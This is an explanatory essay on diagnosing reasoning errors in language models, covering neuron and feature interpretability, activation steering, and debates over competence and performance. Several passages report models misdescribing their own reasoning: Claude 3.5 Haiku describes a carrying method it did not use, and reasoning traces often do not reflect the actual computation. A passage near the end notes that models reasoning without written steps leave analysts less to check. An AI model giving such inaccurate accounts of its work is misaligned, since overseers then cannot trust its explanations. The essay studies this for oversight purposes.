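People's reasoning was usually less coherent when they got a problem wrong, but models' reasoning stayed almost as coherent, so a reader would have less warning that a model's answer was wrong. This agrees with the high ratings for clinical reasoning in Braitsch and colleagues' study. A lack of checking was a better sign of failure in models, though it may result from the problem rather than cause the error, since some problems offer less to check.

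The comparison between people and models has weaknesses. The published averages imply that people solved about 38% of the problems and models about 80%, so the models probably failed on harder problems than people did. Some of the people may have given up, which would also make their speech less coherent. The researchers developed their coding rules on human traces, so the categories may fit people better than models.

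They also tested whether the patterns in successful traces could improve reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned these patterns into instructions for each type of problem, such as identifying the conflicting positions in a dilemma before suggesting solutions. With these instructions, the five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems and 18.8 points on dilemmas, while results for weaker models were mixed. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation that the patterns matter. But dilemmas have no answer key, so the grader compared each response with one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. Because Claude also wrote the instructions, they could have raised the scores by making the responses more like its own.

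## Tracing arithmetic errors inside the network

In 2024, several leading language models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. A model might make this error because it compares 11 with 8 as whole numbers, as some schoolchildren do. Or it might treat the numbers as dates, Bible verses or software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.8. Both explanations predict the same wrong answer, and a model's own account of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer. Researchers can look for evidence in the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, and can change some of them to see whether the answer changes.

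### Neurons, features and suppression

A neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. The higher the activation, the more strongly the neuron adds a fixed pattern to the list of numbers that determines the next token. This raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others.

A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Some researchers therefore train a second network that imitates the original network's neurons using a larger set of units, called features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024.

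To suppress a neuron or feature, researchers set its activation to zero or a negative value and let the model finish its computation. For example, Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Texas were active, although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". So the model had at least partly worked out the state first, instead of only recalling a sentence that links Dallas with Austin.

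### Dates, Bible verses and decimals

In October 2024, the research laboratory Transluce investigated the decimal error in Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. Its tool showed which neurons had most influenced an answer, with a short description of each. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had trained a language model to write these descriptions for every neuron in the network, as reported in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the descriptions of the most influential neurons mentioned dates and Bible verses. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model became more accurate on such comparisons.

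This is stronger evidence than the wrong answer alone, which fits every explanation equally well. If the neurons had been active but irrelevant, suppressing them should have changed nothing. But the suppression doesn't identify the whole cause. Suppose the model gives "9.11" a score of 2.4 and "9.8" a score of 2.0, and chooses between them with probabilities proportional to *e* raised to the score. It then answers "9.8" 40% of the time. If the Bible neurons contribute 0.6 to the score of "9.11", suppressing them raises this to 55%. Removing 0.6 from any other source, such as neurons that compare 11 with 8, would have the same effect.

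Matched questions can help narrow down the cause. No book of the Bible has more than 150 chapters and no month has 160 days, so a model misled by dates and verses should do better on 160.11 and 160.8, while a model that compares 11 with 8 should do just as badly. If suppressing the date and verse neurons merely makes the model favour shorter decimals, it will cause new errors on 9.85 and 9.8, where the longer decimal is larger. Suppressing an equal number of other active neurons would show whether the effect is specific to dates and verses.

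The neuron descriptions are another source of doubt. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in the same Llama model that promotes the word "John" in reference to both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Its automatic description, of the kind Choi and colleagues produced, covers when the neuron is active and does not mention John. A neuron with a label about Bible verses could similarly affect the answer in some other way, such as by promoting the larger of two whole numbers.

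### Two routes to 95

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing 5, carrying 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did something else when it answered immediately. It used two routes at the same time:

- **Rough size:** features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

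The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough route's estimate can be off by several units without making the answer wrong, because the neighbouring candidates, 85 and 105, are each ten away from 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They traced the calculation again in this longer prompt and found the same two routes. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it, but learned to add separately, as training adjusted its network until the answers were right. An analyst who trusted the model's description would look for forgotten carries, even though the model had not used the school method.

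The two methods can produce the same mistake. A pupil who forgets the carry answers 85, and so does a model whose rough estimate is 89, because 85 is the closest number to 89 that ends in 5. Other errors could distinguish the methods. Forgetting a carry never makes an answer too large, whereas an estimate of 101 would give 105. The sum 33 + 52 has no carry to forget, but a poor estimate could still give 75 or 95. These predictions follow from the two methods, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test them, because they traced sums that the model got right.

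Other experiments give better evidence that the last-digit features do what their labels suggest. The feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 was active in a list of academic references, just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and the model correctly predicted 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The model therefore used part of its addition method in a text that contained no written sum.

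Features can also suggest errors that the model could make but avoids. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, while features that responded to the multiplication helped it use 9 as an intermediate result. If the multiplication features were too weak, the model might stop at 9 instead of continuing to 27. It would then seem to have misread the question, even though its addition was correct.

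### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons in four pretrained models, mainly Llama 3 8B, as the models answered short problems such as 226 − 68. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the correct answers. Many of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others activate when, for example, the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer, but together they give 158 the highest score.

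To test this, the researchers suppressed all the neurons that followed one type of rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems the rule covered, and by less on other problems. Some accuracy remained because several rules support each answer. When they suppressed neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem, accuracy fell much further. Suppressing the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply had a far smaller effect.

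Nikankin and colleagues then compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly with 50 it had got wrong. On average, slightly more neurons applied to the failed problems, although the team had expected that fewer rules might. These neurons gave less total support to the right answer in the failed problems, because some did not respond to a problem they should have covered and others promoted the right number only weakly. The difference in support was small, so it leaves much of the variation between problems unexplained.

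This account predicts different errors from those a subtraction bug would cause. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger would get 242 for 226 − 68, and would get every problem that requires borrowing wrong. A model with many narrow rules might solve 226 − 68 but fail on 228 − 69. When it fails, its answer should satisfy many of the same rules as the right one. If it got 226 − 68 wrong, for example, it might answer 168, which is in the same range as the correct answer, 158, and ends in the same digit. The comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers doesn't test this prediction, because it measured support for the correct number, not which wrong number the model gave.

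The findings are also consistent with these models having a method for addition. Estimating the size of a sum and working out its last digit is a sound way to add if the estimate is close enough, and a network could do this with many small rules. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that treat each number up to some limit (1,000 for Llama 3 8B) as one token, and they acknowledge that a model that processes one digit at a time might add differently. Their experiments also covered only answers given without written steps.

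### Changing the response to believable conclusions

Researchers have also used a model's activations to reduce content effects, in which the believability of a conclusion influences judgements of whether it follows. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that "valid" and "true" have similar directions in a model's activations, and used this to design a correction. They took the model's average activations when it judged arguments, subtracted its average activations when it judged single statements, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at one layer.

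In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect from 34.8 to 7.2 points, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many errors as before, and the correction mostly spread them more evenly between believable and unbelievable conclusions. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 21.3 to 4.3 points and accuracy reportedly rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The paper also gives 96.7% as the same model's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning, so the figure may be a copying error.

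The overlap between the two directions can't fully explain the bias, because when the models reasoned step by step, their content effects shrank greatly but the directions remained about as similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from training text, in which valid arguments usually have true premises and therefore true conclusions. They did not test this explanation.

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tried a different correction on eight small models. They subtracted the average activations behind biased wrong answers from those behind correct answers, and added a multiple of the result. These are the results for five models, without worked examples in the prompt:

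| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after | Best multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 17.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 | −1.5 |

The last column makes the correction harder to interpret. A positive multiple moves the activations towards those associated with correct answers, so it should help if the direction represents unbiased reasoning. But two of these models did best with a negative multiple. Valentino and colleagues found that the sign controls the balance between accuracy on valid and on invalid arguments. The direction may therefore partly represent a tendency to answer "valid", and changing that tendency can lower a measured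 content effect without improving the model's logic.

A version for models that did not respond chooses the sign separately for each argument. It compares the model's activations with stored activations for arguments whose validity is known, and uses the most similar ones to guess whether the new argument is valid. This raised accuracy by up to 15 points. Much of the gain may come from the guess itself, since the method predicts the correct verdict and then pushes the model accordingly. Even so, the result suggests that the activations contained information about validity that the model's answers did not fully reflect. The corrections carried over only partly to other reasoning tasks.

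### Limits in late 2026

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those cases, the features capture only part of the computation. The method takes the model's attention as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one number and not another, which is a serious gap when studying errors caused by irrelevant details in a word problem.

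Researchers also disagree about which units to study. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the common view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. They add that even a perfect set of features could have strong connections between them that play no useful part in the model's behaviour. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons contribute to several features, and that they can now understand most neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap's results partly support Cammarata, since a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. If this holds generally, and if the descriptions cover what each neuron adds to the answer, suppressing neurons gives clearer evidence than many researchers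 assumed.

A newer method translates activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations and another to reconstruct them from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward a faithful description. A description that mentions dates would therefore justify suppressing the relevant activity to see whether the answer changes, but could not replace that test.

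Two leading research groups have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves analysts less text to check for errors. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods for examining activations directly.

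## What an error can show about the reasoning behind it

Researchers have traced very few errors inside a network, so they usually have to infer the reasoning from the answers. Much of the debate about such inferences uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence (what a system can do) and performance (what it does on a given occasion). Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that performance can overstate or understate competence, since a student can do well on an exam by cheating or do badly by panicking despite being well prepared.

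### Errors that no person would make

A teacher can infer a lot from a few correct answers because people who can give them can usually do related tasks too. A strange error suggests that a model's abilities aren't linked in the same way, which casts doubt on what its correct answers show. GPT-4o could define an ABAB rhyme scheme but paired "out" with "soft". If no person who understood the definition would do that, GPT-4o's correct definition probably came from something other than human understanding.

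Researchers made the same argument about image recognition. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes networks that recognized ordinary photographs about as well as people, but labelled an overturned school bus a snowplow and a pattern of meaningless noise a crossword puzzle. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that language models also compare well with people at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but that their performance declines quickly when the test differs from the examples they learned from.

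The argument depends on evidence that people would not make the same error under the same conditions. The image network had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person could have described the noise as black and white bars. When Zhou and Firestone showed people such images with a few of the same labels, people picked the network's label more often than chance.

Error analysis also needs to take people's own mistakes into account. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, which means judging other systems against an inflated idea of human ability. For example, a researcher might excuse a person's grammatical slip as a lapse of attention but take a model's slip as proof that it lacks the rule.

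### Failures that come from the test

Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall. Yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats than at one in which the object rests on a surface. They may understand that objects fall but have poor control of their hands. Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should also distinguish a lack of understanding from other limits on performance. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each.

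One study added a simulated human retina to image networks, then altered a photograph of a cat until the networks classified it as a dog. People who saw the altered photograph briefly also tended to call it a dog. Earlier alterations had caused networks to misclassify images but were invisible to people, so some of the apparent difference in how people and networks process images may have come from the limits of the eye.

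*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) examines how difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability being tested affect 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the more demanding grammar test, the model had to say which of two sentences was more correct, for example "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the less demanding one, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences.

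Models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. The relation between gap and model size was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and completing patterns of digits, three of the four abilities tested. The result for digits is harder to interpret because the researchers compared writing an answer with choosing from a list, and a model that guesses will do better with a list. The grammar tests avoid this problem because both have two options, but the grammar result was only just significant (*p* = 0.046).

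Removing a demand from a task can also confirm that the demand didn't cause an error. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so the coat costs $1.50. On puzzles of this kind, the larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer (here, $3), even when the test only compared the probabilities they gave to the right and wrong answers. Difficulty in writing out an answer can't explain that preference.

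Giving people and models different instructions can distort a comparison between them. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A model may also fail because it does too little computation before it answers, or because one internal mechanism interferes with another. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the first cause with an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it writes anything. The model had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because "the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions but switched to the correct answer,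 "glow sticks", after more.

A model's defender can explain away any reasoning failure by blaming another skill the task requires. In one type of letter puzzle, ABC becomes ABE and the solver must change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Models did well on these puzzles but worse when Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues, who had reported the earlier successes, replied that the new version requires counting places in the alphabet, which models do badly without running code. Researchers could test this explanation by asking for the letter two places after O in the scrambled alphabet, with no analogy to solve. If the model can answer that but still fails the puzzle, difficulty with counting is a poor explanation for the failure.

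Some failures remain after such checks. Nine image networks stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one of these problems, a million training examples didn't help the best network, although people need about six. Firestone considers this a deep difference, and the researchers who ran the test attributed it to the networks passing information only forwards. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that such reasoning may not require connections from later stages back to earlier ones. The failure is good evidence about those nine networks, but weaker evidence about what all networks of their type can learn.

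### Understanding in degrees and parts

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, reject the assumption that a model either matches humans in an ability or lacks it altogether. They criticize Tomer Ullman for drawing too general a conclusion from tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In a standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted this belief, but often predicted it even when the bag was transparent. Ullman concluded that such models probably have no theory of mind.

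Pi and colleagues later found that many errors of this kind disappeared when the prompt spelled out the physical facts, such as that people can see into a transparent bag. The models may therefore have been able to represent beliefs but missed what "transparent" implied. This defence is only partly convincing, because working out what another person can see is arguably part of theory of mind, and the extra sentence may have supplied some of the reasoning that the test was supposed to measure.

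Queloz and Beckmann offer a more detailed account of partial understanding. They call language models polyphonic, meaning that many mechanisms contribute to each answer and may support or oppose one another. On their view, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its answer comes from "sound circuitry", which is internal machinery that reflects the relevant structure of the subject, that the model applies correctly, and that controls the answer.

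Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general the machinery is, from its hold, which is how reliably the model applies that machinery and lets it control the output. GPT-4o could use its knowledge of rhyme schemes to define one or check whether two words rhyme, but that knowledge did not control what it wrote in the poem. Queloz and Beckmann think that calling this an illusion of understanding ignores the parts that worked.

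The best support for their view comes from models that had useful internal mechanisms and still gave wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues trained a small network to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. It nearly always produced legal turns, but its occasional errors implied impossible streets, and it did badly when forced to make detours. The researchers concluded that it was far from having learned the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas then recovered an accurate map from the network's activations. They traced the errors to the mechanism that marks the taxi's position on that map. Its signal was too weak on long routes and detours.

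Millière and Rathkopf warn that a pattern found inside a network may contribute little to its behaviour, so recovering a map does not by itself prove that the network used it. Rai and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from an experiment on matching brackets, because their intervention changed the answers. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms in models that were failing the task could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. A user gets the wrong answer whether the model lacks a reliable mechanism or has one that unreliable mechanisms override, but knowing which is the case can help a developer choose a fix. A model that lacks the mechanism may need more pretraining, while one that has it may only need further training to give it more influence over the answer.

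### Errors that people also make

Correct answers reveal little about how someone reached them, because every sound method gives the same ones. Unusual wrong answers reveal more because fewer methods produce them. If two pupils make the same odd mistakes throughout an exam, a teacher will suspect a common source. Similarly, if a theory of human reasoning predicts which fallacies a model will commit on new problems, and changes that help people also help the model, the model may reason in ways similar to people.

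Language models may make the same errors as people because they learn from human writing, which can pass on the errors without the process that caused them. For example, gpt-oss-120B showed some biases only when the prompt named the psychological experiment. Knowledge of the experiment explains this more easily than a human-like process does.

Different processes can also produce the same error by coincidence. For example, a forgotten carry and a poor estimate can both lead to 85 for 36 + 59.

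Solving a problem differently from people isn't evidence that a model lacks ability. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that a model has no real competence unless it solves a problem as people do "mechanistic chauvinism". Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't add the way people are taught to in school, but a method that works reliably on new sums should count as competence.

### Comparing explanations by likelihood

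Each of these arguments treats an error as evidence for one explanation over another. How much evidence it provides depends on how likely each explanation made it:

odds after the error = odds before × P(error | explanation 1) / P(error | explanation 2)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the error leaves the odds unchanged, however strange or human it looks.

In the astronomy problem, for example, a model wrongly concludes that moon 2 is visible. It may have dropped the other alternatives too early, or simply repeated the statement that occurs in both premises. If each habit would produce this answer 60% of the time, the ratio is 1. More problems of the same form would not help distinguish the habits, because both would keep producing the same answers.

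A better question has a tempting conclusion that occurs only once in the premises:

- Either the box contains a coin and a key, or it contains a ring and a stamp.
- The box contains a coin.

Dropping the second alternative leads to the conclusion that there is a key. This does not follow, because the box could contain a coin, a ring and a stamp. A model that repeats what the premises share would instead answer that there is a coin, which is true but adds nothing. With invented probabilities, the comparison looks like this:

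| Answer | Early dropping | Repetition | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Moon 2 is visible" | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| "There is a key" | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| "There is a coin" | 20% | 80% | 0.25 |

If both explanations were equally likely at the start, one "key" answer would raise the probability of early dropping to about 92%, and one "coin" answer would lower it to 20%.

This comparison omits a third explanation, that the model might take each list as the complete contents of the box. Under that reading, which the researcher did not intend, a box with a coin must contain a key and nothing else, so "key" would be correct. To test this, the researcher could add that the box may also contain other things, including items from the other list. A model that had misread the question should then stop answering "key", while one that drops alternatives too early should often still give that answer.

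How strange an error is matters less than how often a model that understood the concept would make it. A model that understands rhyme but processes tokens instead of sounds is fairly likely to write bad rhymes, so they are weak evidence that it doesn't understand rhyme. GPT-4o's failure on the triangle problem is stronger evidence of a missing concept, because the problem requires little besides the rule the model had just stated.

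Attributing an error to the test is more convincing when it leads to a further prediction, such as that the model will succeed once the test's extra demand is removed. The view that understanding comes in parts fits almost any mixture of right and wrong answers, so the answers alone are rarely evidence for it. The bracket experiment is evidence for it, because researchers raised the model's accuracy to nearly 100% by strengthening a mechanism it already had, which would be very unlikely to work if the model had no sound mechanism.

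### What success can show

Correct answers need the same test, since a model that relies on a shortcut may be right as often as one that understands the task. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative. Part of what it had learned was which actors' names went with good or bad reviews, and changing a name often reversed the classification.

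Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter standard for competence. A model must answer correctly across a whole family of problems, including longer ones and equivalent wordings. Their test prompt describes a line of people through shuffled comparisons, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and the question is about the two people at the ends. A second version rewords some comparisons as "Bob is behind Amy".

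With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 averaged 73.1% accuracy across the two versions and got both right for 56.8% of the lines. The second figure is slightly higher than the roughly 53% we would expect if the errors in the two versions were independent (0.731² ≈ 0.53), so it does not show that the rewording itself caused the inconsistency.

A model could score perfectly on this test by using a shortcut. Because Amy is at one end of the line, any sentence that puts her in front of someone shows that she is in front of everyone. A model can find that sentence and ignore the rest. A question about two people in the middle of the line would rule this out. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut, and also that a failure on the test does not identify its cause.

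The dispute over success has sharpened as models have solved research problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay from July 2026, discusses an OpenAI reasoning model that had solved the unit distance problem in May. The problem is to determine how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati accepts the achievement but suspects that such models mostly rely on "approximate retrieval". Melanie Mitchell explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that this means a model can piece together an answer from similar material without having seen the question before.

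Kambhampati argues, in part, that reasoning traces may not mean what they appear to mean. When his laboratory replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. Another group found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' traces barely affected their answers to mathematics questions. These results are good reasons not to read a trace as a record of the computation. They are weaker evidence that models do not reason, since a model that did the important reasoning internally could also perform well with a bad trace.

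Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a human would, and that anyone can read its chain of thought. OpenAI published a rewritten summary instead of the chain of thought itself, so readers can check the proof but not how the model reached it. Bubeck also attributed the failures Apple's researchers found to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

By late 2026, AI had proved major open conjectures in mathematics, which refutes the claim that language models are generally unable to reason. The proofs were new, so the models could not have memorized them, and a system that could only imitate the steps of familiar solutions would have had almost no chance of finding them. Stretching "approximate retrieval" to include constructing new proofs would make the term hard to distinguish from reasoning and useless for predicting what models can't do.

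The proofs are very weak evidence that a model doesn't make specific, repeatable errors. A model that tends to lose one checker when it copies a long row, or to prefer the last option in a list, is almost as likely to prove a theorem as one without that weakness, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The conditions also differ, because a developer can let a model attempt a proof many times and keep only an attempt that passes a check, while someone who asks for a diagnosis may see a single answer and have no way to check it.

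A strong model can still have a narrow weakness. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored over 99% on both versions of Jiang and Zhai's test when the line had up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the original version and 65% on the reworded one. The prompt for the longer test also presented the comparisons differently, so length may not be the only cause. A newer model could prove an open conjecture and still have the same weakness, so researchers would have to run the test on it to find out.
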